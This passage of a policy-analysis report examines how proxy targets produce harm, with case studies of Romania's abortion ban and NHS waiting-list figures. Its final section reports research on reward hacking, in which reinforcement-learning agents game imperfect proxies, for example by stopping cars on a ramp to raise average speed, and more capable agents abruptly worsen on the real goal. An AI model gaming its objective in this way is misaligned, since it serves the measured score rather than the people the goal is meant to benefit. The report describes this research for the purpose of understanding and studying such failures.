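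The policy was an immediate success as measured by the birth rate. Births doubled between 1966 and 1967, and the total fertility rate rose from 1.9 to 3.6, according to Horga, Gerdts and Potts in *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*. Neighbouring countries had no similar rise. From 1967 to 1971, Romania's rate was about 3.2, while the average for five other Soviet bloc countries was about 2.15.

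The rate then fell as women found illegal contraceptives and abortions. It was 2.9 by 1970 and 2.2 in the early 1980s, though the ban was still in force.

Maternal deaths rose from 85 per 100,000 live births in 1965 to 169 in 1989, when unsafe abortion accounted for 147 of the 169. The new government repealed the ban within days of Ceaușescu's fall in December 1989, and within a year maternal mortality had halved. Benson, Andersen and Samandari (2011), in *Reductions in abortion-related mortality following policy reform*, report that deaths from abortion alone fell from 148 to 58 per 100,000 live births in that first year. Deaths from other obstetric causes had been declining throughout the ban, so a general collapse in maternity care can't explain the rise. The timing of the rise and fall strongly suggests that the ban was the cause.

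A common estimate is that unsafe abortion killed about 10,000 Romanian women while the ban lasted. In Our World in Data's *The human cost of unsafe abortions* (2026), Hannah Ritchie reports that a search for the original source of that number found nothing solid. She therefore made a new estimate by multiplying the number of births by an average of about 100 deaths per 100,000 births. The result was around 9,500, which makes the common estimate rough but plausible.

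Köksal and colleagues cite unofficial estimates that 150,000 to 200,000 children were abandoned by their families or placed in institutions by the state. The orphanages were dirty and badly understaffed, and many of the children developed infectious diseases or disabilities. Poorer women suffered most, because they could least afford to get an abortion elsewhere or raise another child. The large generation born just after the ban also crowded the schools and did worse in education and work than children born just before it.

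Romania is an extreme case. Ritchie estimates that around 20 percent of Romanian women of reproductive age had an abortion each year before the ban, and the highest national rate today is less than half that. A ban elsewhere would probably affect births much less, although it could kill women in the same way.

The Romanian figures also show why anyone listing solutions needs to ask how people will respond to each one. Banning abortion raises the share of pregnancies carried to birth, but women responded by ending pregnancies in secret, which brought the birth rate back down and caused the deaths. An official who checked the target in 1968 would not have seen how large either effect would become.

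### What the list implies about the proposer

Coercion is on the list because it would raise the rate. Its inclusion is not evidence of what the people now proposing a fertility target want, and most of them may never have considered it. They could be thinking only of childcare. Even the label "pronatalist" does little to clarify what someone has in mind, because people use it in so many ways, and UNFPA avoids it where possible for that reason. A later section covers how to word such a finding.

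UNFPA objects to fertility targets themselves. Its 2025 report defines them as changes in births, birth rates or fertility rates that a state policy aims for, and it "does not recommend such objectives". In the accompanying summary, UNFPA argues that most fertility policies fail, that some have the opposite effect, and that past attempts to steer fertility have led to coercion and human rights abuses.

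The summary's claim that trying to make people have more babies "doesn't work" is too strong. Ceaușescu's government raised the birth rate and kept it well above that of neighbouring countries for several years. UNFPA's warning about coercion is better supported, because a forced birth counts towards a birth target as much as a wanted one.

Zerzan (2025), the senior editor of the UNFPA report, suggests that even a policy without coercion may reduce fertility in the long run if people see it as an attempt to make them have children. A policy they see as supporting their choices may help them have more. If that is right, two governments could offer the same childcare grant and get different results because one announced it alongside a target. The list would then need a separate entry for the announcement.

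### Dark logic models

An analyst can use a formula to find ways of changing a number, but it is much less help in working out what other effects those ways would have. Public health researchers have developed methods for identifying these effects.

Evaluators often draw a *logic model*, a diagram of how a programme's resources and activities should produce its intended results. In *'Dark logic'*, Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014) propose also drawing a *dark logic model*, a diagram of how the same programme could cause harm. They illustrate it with an English scheme that one of them had helped to evaluate.

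The Young People's Development Programme ran from 2004 to 2007 and aimed to reduce teenage pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school. Youth workers provided extra education, sport, arts and mentoring to 13- to 15-year-olds whom professionals considered at risk. *Health outcomes of youth development programme in England* (Wiggins, Bonell and colleagues, 2009) followed 2,724 young people, comparing 27 places that had the programme with 27 similar places that did not. CYP Now's *Youth project may have increased teenage pregnancies* reported that 16 percent of the girls in the programme became pregnant, against 6 percent in the comparison group. Truancy was also more than twice as common in the programme group.

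The study was not randomised, and many participants dropped out, so some of the gap may have existed from the start. But the gap remained large after the evaluators adjusted for other differences between the groups. They concluded that the programme was at best ineffective and probably harmful. They couldn't test why it might have done harm, because they had not considered this beforehand and so had not collected the necessary data.

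Bonell and colleagues re-examined the case using three approaches, starting with the pressures on the people running the programme. The government had set targets for recruiting and keeping participants, and had paid less attention to whether providers delivered the programme as designed. Some providers met the targets by enrolling pupils whose schools sent them on day release instead of to lessons. Interviews and other qualitative research later confirmed this. Bonell and colleagues suggest that missing lessons to attend a scheme for troubled teenagers may have led the pupils to see themselves as deviant.

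Next they compared the programme with similar ones. CAS-Carrera, an American scheme with good results, had not selected teenagers for risky behaviour. Other schemes had, and in some of them the teenagers had encouraged one another to take more risks. Finally, they considered what evaluators could have learned by talking to local managers early on. Staff were extremely anxious about recruitment, and many saw the programme mainly as a way to pay for work they were already doing.

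Recruitment was a proxy target for helping teenagers at risk, and day release was a possibly harmful way to meet it. Using a formula, the analyst would have identified "number of participants" and perhaps the schools as a source of them. But the analyst had to know the people involved to find out that staff were anxious enough to use that source, and how doing so might affect the pupils.

Bonell and colleagues also checked 43 study plans funded by Britain's main public health research programme for evidence that evaluators were neglecting harm. Fourteen did not mention harm, and 17 considered only whether the intervention might worsen the outcomes it was supposed to improve. Just one planned to investigate how harm might come about.

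That is good evidence of a gap, but not that dark logic fills it, because Bonell and colleagues already knew about the pregnancies when they worked out how someone could have foreseen them. Other teams have since built dark logic models in advance. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the plan for a trial of volunteer alcohol advisers, includes one made with the same three approaches, though a plan can't show whether the forecasts came true. *Hospital at home (virtual wards)*, which covers hospital-level care in patients' homes, calls its dark logic model invaluable, but this is the judgement of the people who made it. Neither paper tests whether teams foresee more real harms with a dark logic model than without one.

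### The CONSEQUENT framework

A team building a dark logic model can still overlook a whole category of harm. Stratil, Biallas and colleagues (2024), in *Development of an overarching framework for anticipating and assessing adverse and other unintended consequences*, offer a checklist called CONSEQUENT to reduce that risk. It has eight areas in which consequences may appear:

- health
- the health system
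- human rights
- acceptability and adherence
- equality and equity
- social and institutional life
- the economy and resources
- the environment

A second list covers eight mechanisms, such as changes in behaviour, perceptions, social norms and markets. Users begin with a logic model of the policy and go through both lists. They then work out which groups the policy could affect differently, read about similar policies, and consult the people affected, including opponents.

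Romania shows how the first list could help. An analyst thinking only about health might have predicted the deaths from unsafe abortion. Considering equality would also lead the analyst to think about women who couldn't afford to get around the ban, and considering social institutions would lead them to ask where an extra quarter of a million children a year would go to school.

Stratil and colleagues built the framework from 18 theoretical papers and 15 systematic reviews, and checked that it could accommodate the findings of four more reviews, which members of their team had carried out or helped with. An early version also showed that most studies on preventing drug use had no structured way of looking for unintended effects or considered only health. This is evidence that the categories fit harms researchers have already recorded and reveal where researchers haven't looked, but there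 is no evidence yet that officials who use the checklist foresee harms they would otherwise miss. Stratil and colleagues call for testing with users.

A checklist also depends on its sources. The team searched mainly health databases and found little on environmental effects. Their example of a market mechanism is a bounty on cobras that leads people to breed them. As the first section explained, there is very little historical evidence for this story.

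### Pre-mortems and morphological analysis

Two older techniques from outside public health can extend the list. In a *pre-mortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member privately writes down the reasons before anyone discusses them. They write first because junior staff may not want to contradict a senior colleague who likes the plan.

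For a proxy target, the usual instructions need a small change. The team should imagine that the fertility rate reached 1.9 on time and that the policy is now a scandal. Someone might then think of clinics that kept women waiting until it was too late for a legal abortion, or of employers who dismissed young women to avoid paying for parental leave. If the team imagines that the rate stayed at 1.6, people will instead list reasons the policy was too weak.

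*Morphological analysis*, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed, is more mechanical. The analyst chooses a few dimensions of the problem, lists the options under each, and considers every combination. For the fertility target, the dimensions might be:

| What changes | Who acts | By what means |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pregnancies | Government | Services |
| Share carried to birth | Clinics | Payments |
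| Timing of births | Employers | Penalties |
| Number of women counted | Relatives | Persuasion |

Taking one item from each column gives 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 combinations. The analyst can cross out the many that make no sense, such as relatives using services to change the number of women counted. Others are easy to miss without the grid. "Share carried to birth, clinics, payments" describes a clinic that is paid for each delivery and so has a reason to talk women out of abortions. "Timing of births, employers, penalties" might be a firm that promotes only women who have already had their children.

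The grid covers every combination of the entries the analyst chose. If the second column leaves out landlords or churches, every combination involving them is missing. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A fourth column with four options would bring the total to 256, more than most people will read with care. Later parts of this report describe computer programs that can do some of this searching.

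The formula is the best starting point because it covers every term in the measure. The grid can then help identify unfamiliar actions under each term. A dark logic model takes much longer to build, so it makes sense to build one only for the few solutions that look both likely and serious, then use CONSEQUENT to check it for missing kinds of harm. A pre-mortem fits into a single meeting and can bring out suspicions that people involved in the policy haven't voiced.

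### Why officials overlook harms

Techniques for finding harm help little if officials have reasons not to look. Oliver, Lorenc and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the unintended consequences of public health policies*, asked British policymakers, evaluators and researchers about this at a one-day workshop. They approached 44 senior officials, and 14 people took part. The sample is small, and those who came may have been unusually willing to discuss failure. But they spoke on condition that their comments would not be attributed, which probably made them franker than they would be in public.

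Some of their explanations concerned how officials design policies. Departments work separately, so colleagues who might question an assumption never see it. Policymakers often have no experience of the services they are changing, and their training encourages them to expect people to respond as rational calculators. Goals may be vague on purpose, because different audiences support a policy for different reasons. Campaigners for Britain's smoking ban, for example, initially presented it as a way to protect employees from other people's smoke, not as a way to get smokers to quit. An analyst who tries to write down a policy's goal may therefore find that its proposer would prefer not to state it.

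Politics also makes harmful effects harder to acknowledge. Workshop participants said that admitting a harmful effect amounts to admitting failure, and that politicians fear being accused of a U-turn. Ministers sometimes change a policy quietly while insisting in public that it continues. Officials also demand stronger proof of harm than of benefit. *Evaluating unintended consequences*, the second paper from the workshop, reports that evaluators learn to play down unwelcome findings because they depend on the same departments for future work.

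Even officials who want to know about a policy's harms may have nowhere to find the information. Drug companies have to report side effects, but most areas of social policy have no regulator that collects reports of harm. Research funders often want evaluators to choose in advance which outcomes to measure, which leaves little room to investigate unexpected effects. The people a policy hurts most also tend to have the least power to get anyone to listen.

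The participants disagreed about whether a better list would help. Some thought officials could anticipate many harms by running pilots and consulting the people affected. Others said nobody can know in detail how a policy will affect every group, and warned that trying to identify every possible consequence creates an "illusion of control". British officials already keep a risk register for each policy, listing each risk, its estimated likelihood and a plan for dealing with it. One practical proposal that would suit both groups was to include dissenting views in the register and revise it as evidence comes in from the people carrying out the policy.

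## England's hospital waiting list as a worked example

The National Health Service (NHS) in England keeps a waiting list for planned hospital care, such as hip replacements, cataract operations and appointments with specialists. The goal is for people who need this care to get it promptly. The main proxy is the share of cases on the list that have waited no more than 18 weeks since referral, and ministers also cite the length of the list.

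The long-standing standard is 92 percent, which the NHS has not met for over a decade. The government has promised that the NHS will meet it again by 2029 and set an interim target of 65 percent for March 2026. The NHS reached 65.3 percent, according to the Health Foundation's *Progress* (2026).

In March 2026 the list held 7.11 million cases belonging to about 6.02 million patients, since a patient can have more than one case. A case joins the list when a GP or other professional refers the patient, which starts a waiting-time clock. The case leaves the list when treatment starts or when the hospital closes it for another reason.

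The IFS, an economic research institute, points out that a shorter list usually, but not always, goes with shorter waits. Removing any case shortens the list, but the share of cases that have waited 18 weeks or less rises if the removed case had waited 40 weeks and falls if it had waited five.

### The formula

The size of the list at the end of any month follows from four numbers:

closing list = opening list + new cases − reported completions − unreported removals

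Hospitals report the size of the waiting list, the number of new cases and the number of completed cases. NHS England, which runs the service, calculates unreported removals as the number needed to make these figures balance, as its *Derived unreported removals* explains.

In December 2025 the list opened at 7.31 million and closed at 7.29 million, according to NHS Providers' *NHS waiting lists fall but patients facing record waits in A&Es* (2026). NHS England (2026) recorded 1,643,445 new cases and 1,426,850 completions that month. The list should have grown by about 217,000, but it shrank by about 20,000. The difference, about 237,000, is the number of unreported removals that month, give or take 10,000 because the list sizes are rounded.

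The same thing happens over a full year. In 2025-26, 21.8 million cases left the list, 18.6 million as reported completions and 3.18 million as unreported removals. These figures come from *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament by health minister Karin Smyth (2026). The list fell from 7.42 million in March 2025 (Healthcare Management, *Blow to Government as waiting lists rise in March*) to 7.11 million a year later. About 21.5 million new cases must therefore have joined, 2.9 million more than the reported completions, so on paper the list fell only because of unreported removals.

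That does not mean that 2.9 million people went without care, since many unreported removals are treatments that hospitals recorded late. To find out what else they might be, an analyst can list the ways of changing each term:

| Term | Who acts, and how | Kind of solution | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | A specialist advises a GP, who treats the patient without a referral | Real improvement or shifted burden | Depends on the advice |
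| New cases | A health board refuses to fund surgery for some patients | Shifted burden | Usually sets it back |
| New cases | A hospital leaves referrals in a queue it doesn't count | Relabelling | Sets it back if referrals get lost |
| Reported completions | A hospital treats more people | Real improvement | Advances it |
| Reported completions | A hospital discharges someone who still needs treatment | Direct harm | Sets it back |
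| Unreported removals | A clerk deletes a duplicate or a case that ended months ago | Relabelling | Little or none |
| Unreported removals | A hospital removes someone who missed a message but still needs care | Direct harm | Sets it back |
| What counts as a case | NHS England moves a type of care to another list | Relabelling | None |

Deleting a duplicate counts as relabelling, but it also makes the number more accurate, so a hospital that does it is doing nothing wrong.

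### Keeping cases off the list

Some ways of reducing referrals are good for patients. Under a scheme called advice and guidance, a GP can consult a specialist and may then be able to treat the patient without sending them to hospital. But the clock starts only at referral, so time spent waiting for the specialist's answer doesn't count. HSJ, a trade magazine for health service managers, reports in *All Waiting lists articles* that delays have grown since officials pushed GPs to use the scheme, and that more than one in five requests now miss NHS England's five-day limit.

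Health boards can also refuse to accept some patients. England has 42 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local services. The charity Arthritis UK found that eight of them set a body mass index threshold for referral to hip or knee surgery, and another 23 encouraged or required patients to lose weight, Newswav reported. The charity fears that boards are doing this to cut waiting lists and costs, though a board might also believe that surgery is riskier for heavier patients. Whatever the motive, the delay can harm patients. Arthritis UK reports that waits of more than six months for these operations worsen quality of life and frailty.

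Other referrals may disappear by accident. Official rules allow no gap between a GP's referral and the patient's entry onto the list, as Smyth told Parliament in *Health Services* (2025). But when the electronic booking system has no appointment to offer, some referrals go into a separate queue, and the system drops them after 180 days if nobody acts. Hospitals are supposed to include this queue in their returns, but Watson and Fisher report in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (2025) that they don't always do so. An unknown number of patients could therefore wait six months and drop out without ever appearing in the published figures.

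NHS England can also change what the list covers. In February 2024 it moved community services to a different data collection, which took about 36,000 cases off the list that month. The Conservative health secretary then announced that "we've cut waiting lists for five months in a row". Smyth, then a Labour MP in opposition, complained that this claim overlooked the change, according to the statistics authority's reply, *Letter from Sir Robert Chote to Karin Smyth MP*. Two years later, Smyth was defending her own government's figures against similar complaints.

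### Completing more cases

The NHS did treat more people. Reported completions rose by 2.8 percent in 2025-26, to a record high. The government gave hospitals £120 million in extra "sprint" funding between January and the March deadline, and hospitals often use such money for evening and weekend clinics. Patients benefit from those clinics even if hospitals can't keep them going.

Hospitals report a completion when treatment starts, but they also report one when a doctor decides not to treat the patient or to monitor them instead, when the patient declines treatment, or when the patient dies. In NHS England's records for 2025, about half of reported completions were for the start of treatment and 29 percent were for a decision not to treat. The records also include 77,874 cases that ended because the patient died before treatment. Smyth notes that many of these deaths will have been unrelated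 to the condition the patient was waiting to have treated.

Most decisions not to treat are probably sound, since many people get better or turn out not to need an operation. But a hospital under pressure could make these decisions too readily, and each one would count as a completion.

### Removing cases without reporting a completion

Many unreported removals result from late paperwork. Suppose a hospital treats someone in March but doesn't record it until May, after the deadline for March's figures. The case leaves the list in May but is never reported as a completion, because hospitals may report only completions from the current month. Hospitals may also remove duplicates and referrals for procedures they don't perform. If a patient misses their first appointment, the rules allow the hospital to cancel the clock as though it had never started. In the totals, all of these look the same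 as the removal of someone who still needs care.

Unreported removals averaged 17 percent of all removals before the pandemic and have averaged 14 percent since 2021. In 2025-26 the share was 14.6 percent, below the pre-pandemic average but above the recent one. At 17 percent, there would have been 3.7 million unreported removals, about half a million more than there were. At 14 percent, there would have been about 130,000 fewer, a difference equal to a large part of the year's 310,000 fall in the list. But NHS England rounds its averages, so that difference could be anywhere from about 20,000 to 240,000.

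NHS England has also matched removals to hospital records. In 2025, at least 73 percent of unreported removals involved some outpatient or inpatient care, compared with at least 87 percent of reported completions. Both figures are minimums because the matching misses some care and excludes scans. They are good evidence that most unreported removals involved people whom hospitals had seen. But one appointment is enough to count as care, so a patient who saw a specialist once and then dropped off the list while waiting for an operation would count.

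Applying these percentages to the 2025-26 totals gives at most about 860,000 unreported removals without recorded care, and at most 2.4 million reported completions without it. Most of the cases that hospitals close without recorded care are probably reported completions, although the political argument has concentrated on unreported removals.

Hospitals gave a valid reason for 113,000 of the unreported removals in 2025. In 49 percent of these the patient had started treatment, almost the same share as for reported completions, and in 11 percent the patient had missed a first appointment. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but they cover only about 4 percent of a year's unreported removals, and hospitals that record a reason may be more careful than those that don't.

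### The £33 payment

Hospitals routinely check their waiting lists for cases that should no longer be there, which the NHS calls *validation*. In 2025-26, NHS England paid £33 for each case that a hospital closed through validation above an agreed baseline, according to Smyth (2026), in *Surgery*.

The year's payments came to £32,535,000, according to a government answer that the Conservative MP Stuart Andrew included in an annex to a letter of complaint, *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (Andrew, 2026). If NHS England paid £33 for every closed case, that total would cover about 986,000 cases. The health department says it does not hold the number of cases removed through validation.

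The payments did not shorten the list by 986,000 cases. Hospitals would have closed some of those cases later anyway, and some patients may have returned. The unreported removals also don't capture the whole effect, because a case counts as a reported completion if the hospital validates it and records the result before the monthly deadline.

The rate is the same whether the closed case is a duplicate, a patient who has recovered or someone who still needs an operation. HSJ later wrote that in January 2025, before the scheme began, it had reported concerns that the scheme could be "wide open to gaming". National guidance is supposed to prevent this by requiring a clinician to agree before a hospital sends a patient back to their GP, and requiring the hospital to write to both the patient and the GP. According to Andrew, ministers have not told Parliament how often hospitals follow this guidance.

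The largest push was a validation "sprint" from April to June 2025. The government estimated that it led to around 250,000 more removals than in the same period a year earlier, but said it had not estimated the return on the money. *Elective recovery on track after validation boost* (Findlay, 2025) quotes NHS England as saying the exercise removed more than 100,000 cases above the baseline in its first six weeks. The list fell by 32,000 in April and, according to *Validations keep wait list recovery on track* (Findlay, 2025), by another 30,000 in May. Without the sprint, it would probably have grown over those two months. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, attributed April's fall to "our interventions and the hard work of NHS staff". Validation was one of the interventions, but the public could easily have taken his statement to mean that hospitals were treating people faster than new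 patients arrived.

### The deadline month

In March 2026, the month of the interim target, there were 351,835 unreported removals, up from 261,553 in February and nearly 100,000 above the average for the previous 12 months, according to The Independent's *Government hits key NHS target to cut waiting times for patients* (2026). The list fell by about 110,000 that month. If unreported removals had stayed at that average and nothing else had changed, it would have fallen by only about 10,000. HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* reports that experts attributed the "majority of the improvement" in March to the spike.

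March had two more working days than February, which explains part of the rise. But the published percentages imply that reported completions went up by about 12 percent, while unreported removals went up by 35 percent.

It is harder to say whether the extra removals decided the 18-week result, because that depends on how long the removed cases had waited. On a list of 7.11 million, adding back about 33,000 cases that had waited more than 18 weeks would have reduced the share within 18 weeks from 65.3 to 65.0 percent. If all 90,000 extra removals since February were long waits, keeping them on the list would have lowered the share to about 64.5 percent, and the government would have missed its target. If their waiting times were typical of the whole list, removing them made no difference to the share.

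In April the list rose back to 7.22 million (Healthcare Management, *Waiting list progress stalls in April*). It shrank slightly in June as unreported removals surged again (Findlay, *All articles by Rob Findlay*). By August it had reached 7.37 million after two monthly rises (Turner, 2026, *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million*).

Hospitals may have stopped running extra clinics after the deadline, or more people may have needed care. GPs may also have referred some of the removed patients again. When a patient leaves the list after 40 weeks and returns with a new referral, the 18-week share improves both times, because the list loses a long wait and then gains a short one. The published totals can't show how often this happened.

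### The charge of massaged figures

Watson and Fisher of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, wrote in August 2025 that the list had fallen in May 2025 even though hospitals reported only 86 completions for every 100 new cases. Reported care therefore could not explain the fall. They did not accuse hospitals of cheating, and they stressed that nobody could tell from public data how many unreported removals were treatments. They also dated the recent rise in unreported removals to September 2023, when the Conservatives were in power and the £33 payment did not exist, so the payment can't have started the rise, though it may have added to it.

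The Times went further, saying that validation was the only reason the list fell by 86,000 in November 2025, a month in which hospitals did 10 percent fewer operations. The health department replied, "This is not true", according to Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists*. The department said that over the latest 12 months hospitals had been completing 55,000 more cases a month than before, while removals through validation had risen by only 13,500 a month. The source of the 13,500 figure is unclear, since the department has told Parliament that it doesn't count validation removals. It may have meant unreported removals.

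Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall*, an independent analysis on a blog about waiting times, is evidence against The Times's explanation. It found that unreported removals were not particularly high in November or December, but warned that the data are too poor for firm conclusions. The evidence that validation was the main cause is much stronger for April and May 2025, and unreported removals of some kind clearly drove the fall in March 2026.

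Ministers have relied heavily on the claim that over 85 percent of removals result from patient care. Hospitals report that share of removals as completions, but many completions are not treatments. Combining NHS England's minimums of 87 and 73 percent also gives a figure of about 85 percent for all removals with some recorded care. The claim is therefore fair if "patient care" includes a single consultation, but wrong if it means treatment.

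MPs took up the argument in the House of Commons on 9 June 2026, when the Conservative Graham Stuart complained of "massaged waiting list numbers". Smyth answered that the rate of unreported removals was "no different now from what it has been before", according to Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists* (2026). That was roughly true of the year as a whole but not of March, when the rate was 17.1 percent, the highest for two years. Luke Evans, another Conservative, said 350,000 people had left the list "with no treatment". NHS England's data don't support that, since about half of the unreported removals with a recorded reason in 2025 were of patients who had started treatment.

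Six days later Andrew sent his letter and annex to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the independent regulator of official figures. He counted 26 attempts by MPs of three parties to get information about removals and validation. Andrew, an opposition politician, judged that four got an answer to the point they raised, 14 got a partial answer and eight got none. One of the eight was a question from the Labour MP Rachael Maskell, and Smyth replied to it on the day Andrew wrote.

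The regulator's reply in July supported his main point about the data. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) said that the figures still met its code of practice, but that they "do not yet clearly distinguish" patients who were treated from those removed without treatment. They also don't identify patients who later rejoin a list. The regulator asked NHS England and the health department to be more open about why cases end. It made no finding that anyone had manipulated the list.

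NHS England had already begun publishing the number of unreported removals each month. In its *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics*, it also promised to study the reasons for them, alongside a nine-week effort to improve hospitals' data in summer and autumn 2026. On 6 November the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to NHS England about its progress on the regulator's recommendations. NHS England does not appear to have published the study's results by early December.

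### Minimum waits

Some of the boards that pay hospitals were deliberately lengthening waits while the hospitals were trying to shorten them. The medical journal The BMJ sent Freedom of Information requests about minimum waiting times to England's integrated care boards, which by then numbered 36, and published the results in September 2026. Of the 35 boards that replied, 17 said they had set a minimum, according to BMJ Group's *The BMJ reveals minimum waits of up to 16 weeks*. The minimums ranged from 12 to 16 weeks, and two boards applied a 16-week minimum to all routine procedures.

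These boards also have a budget target to meet. If a hospital treats patients sooner, the board must pay for more operations this year. A minimum wait delays some of that cost until next year.

If 100 patients join the list each week and everyone waits eight weeks, the list holds 800 people, or 1,600 if everyone waits 16 weeks. The 18-week share is 100 percent in both cases, because the target measures only whether patients are treated within 18 weeks. A board can therefore save money with a 16-week minimum and, in principle, still meet the waiting-time standard. In practice, that minimum leaves only two weeks to treat everyone, which is very little time. Humber and North Yorkshire plans for an *average* wait of 16 weeks, so some of its patients are likely to wait more than 18.

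The president of the Royal College of Surgeons of England, Tim Lane, warned that patients ready for treatment would spend longer in pain and that some would get worse. Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust partly defended minimum waits, saying they can be a fair way to spread a fixed budget across a population, although she worried that boards had no clear method for doing so. If the money would otherwise run out in January, a minimum wait may protect people referred late in the year. NHS England has told boards that minimum waits of more than 18 weeks are "not acceptable", according to HSJ's *ICBs told to 'urgently review unacceptable waiting times'*.

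The conflict between the two targets extends beyond these boards. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) concludes that the government is unlikely to achieve any of its goals for the NHS because its demands on the service compete with each other.

### Which harms are established

The minimum waits are the best-documented of these practices because the boards confirmed them. They make patients wait longer than their hospital would otherwise need them to, though nobody has measured how much worse off this leaves those patients or how many others benefit from the money saved. The weight thresholds for joint surgery also exist, but Arthritis UK's findings don't show how many people they exclude or what happens to them afterwards.

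There is much less evidence that hospitals are removing people who still need care. GB News' *NHS found to be booting patients from waiting lists* reported that some patients lost their places after failing to respond to text messages. In an exercise covering hundreds of thousands of cases, hospitals have probably removed some people who still need care, but no published figure shows how often this happens or whether the £33 payment makes it more common. It is also unclear how many people lose their place in the 180-day booking queue, or how many hospitals discharge patients too early and report their cases as completed.

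NHS England could settle much of this with data it already has or could collect. It has matched removals to hospital visits, so it could probably also match them to later referrals of the same patient to the same specialty. If many patients were referred again within six months, that would be strong evidence of wrongful removals, especially if the rate was higher at the hospitals that had earned the most from the £33 payment. A low rate would be weaker evidence that the removals were correct, because some wrongly removed patients give up or pay for private treatment.

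A random check of patient records would deal with that problem. Clinicians from other hospitals could review 1,000 of March's unreported removals, contact the patients and decide which had still needed care. If they found 20, the true rate would probably be between 1 and 3 percent. Even a rate of 2 percent would mean about 7,000 wrongful removals that month. The same reviewers could also check a sample of reported completions that involved no treatment. Nobody in the dispute has asked for this, but those completions may account for more of the harm.

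## Using optimisers to find ways of meeting a target

A list of ways to meet a target, drawn up by hand, contains only what its makers thought of. An analyst can extend it by running a computer optimiser on the target. The program has no information about the target's purpose, so it returns whatever scores best, including methods that any official would reject. It can return a harmful method without any malice, because the method was available and the target rewarded it.

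To search for ways of meeting a target, researchers build a simulator, decide which actions the optimiser can take, and give it the proxy as its score. They also write a second score that represents the goal and hide it from the optimiser. If the first score rises while the second falls, the optimiser has found a harmful way to meet the target.

### Traffic, pandemics and insulin

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tried nine imperfect proxies in four simulators. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually does more of what scored well.

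In one simulator, cars join a busy highway from a ramp. A program controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars, and the others behave like human drivers. The goal was short journeys without much hard acceleration, but one proxy replaced journey time with the average speed of all the cars. Small programs learned to merge their cars, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but this shifted the burden, in the sense used earlier, to the people in the stopped cars, who never arrived.

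The pandemic simulator models a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the program sees the results of infection tests, then tightens, loosens or keeps the social-distancing rules, which have five levels. The goal combined health, the economy and political cost, but one proxy left out political cost. Larger programs imposed strict rules earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this policy as a failure because strict rules without visible illness might cause unrest, but some health officials would choose it.

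The insulin simulator raises the same difficulty. Pan and colleagues rewarded the program for reducing a diabetic patient's health risk, but measured success by the patient's total costs. The larger programs gave more insulin, which made the patient safer but cost more, and this too counted as a failure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reversed the roles, using health as the goal and a proxy that favoured saving money on insulin. The hidden score depends on somebody's view of the goal, so an analyst should agree the score with the proposer before running a search.

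Laidlaw and colleagues also compared each program with a baseline of ordinary behaviour, such as a standard model of human driving. The table gives the programs' and baselines' scores on the goal. Scores closer to zero are better, and the units differ between rows.

| Simulator | Goal | Proxy | Baseline | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short total journey time | Average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
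| Pandemic | Health, economy and political cost | The same without political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | Patient's health | Gives priority to saving on insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The last column shows that the baseline could have been improved in all three cases, but optimising the proxy made outcomes worse, by a factor of about 25 in the traffic simulator and eight in the insulin simulator.

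Each proxy looked reasonable beforehand because it correlated with the goal under ordinary behaviour. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so in data from real roads, faster traffic would go with shorter journeys and the problem would not be visible. Laidlaw and colleagues define *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy until the result serves the goal less well than the baseline does, which is close to this report's definition of a harmful solution. They also tested penalties for straying from the baseline, a remedy that a later section covers.

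### Sudden drops as programs become more capable

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, more capable programs did worse on the goal for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five the drop was abrupt. The researchers made the programs between 100 and 10,000 times larger, depending on the simulator, and at some size the behaviour changed in kind. At one program size the car on the ramp merged, and at the next it stopped, so nobody could have predicted the drop by extending the earlier trend.

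The researchers also increased optimisation pressure in three ways other than size. When they gave the traffic program finer control over acceleration, its proxy score stayed about the same but its score on the goal fell. More infection testing had a similar but smaller effect in the pandemic simulator. In Riverraid, an old video game about flying a plane up a river, longer training at first improved both scores and then lowered the score on the goal.

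An analyst who tested the speed target with only a small program would therefore have found nothing wrong with it. It is safer to run the search at several strengths and check both the program's behaviour and its score each time. Pan and colleagues also tried several automatic warning systems that compared a program's actions with those of a trusted one, but each did little better than guessing on at least one task.

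### Searching for many different solutions

An optimiser normally returns only the best answer it finds. But responders only have to meet the target, and different responders may do so in different ways. *Modelling to generate alternatives* is a planning technique that treats the target as a fixed requirement and searches for solutions that differ from each other as much as possible.

Suppose a hospital has to take 100 cases off its waiting list. It can do up to 60 extra operations, close up to 80 cases by checking its records, and turn away up to 50 referrals. Turning people away costs the least and operations cost the most. An optimiser first finds the cheapest plan, which is to turn away 50 referrals and close 50 cases through record checks. It then looks for a plan that meets the target within an agreed budget but uses the first plan's actions as little as possible. If the budget is large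 enough, the second plan has 60 operations and removes the other 40 cases by the other two methods.

The second plan shows that even a hospital determined to treat people can't meet this target through operations alone. At least 40 cases must leave some other way, and the proposer would probably want to know that. A person can work this out on paper with three actions, but a real service might have hundreds.

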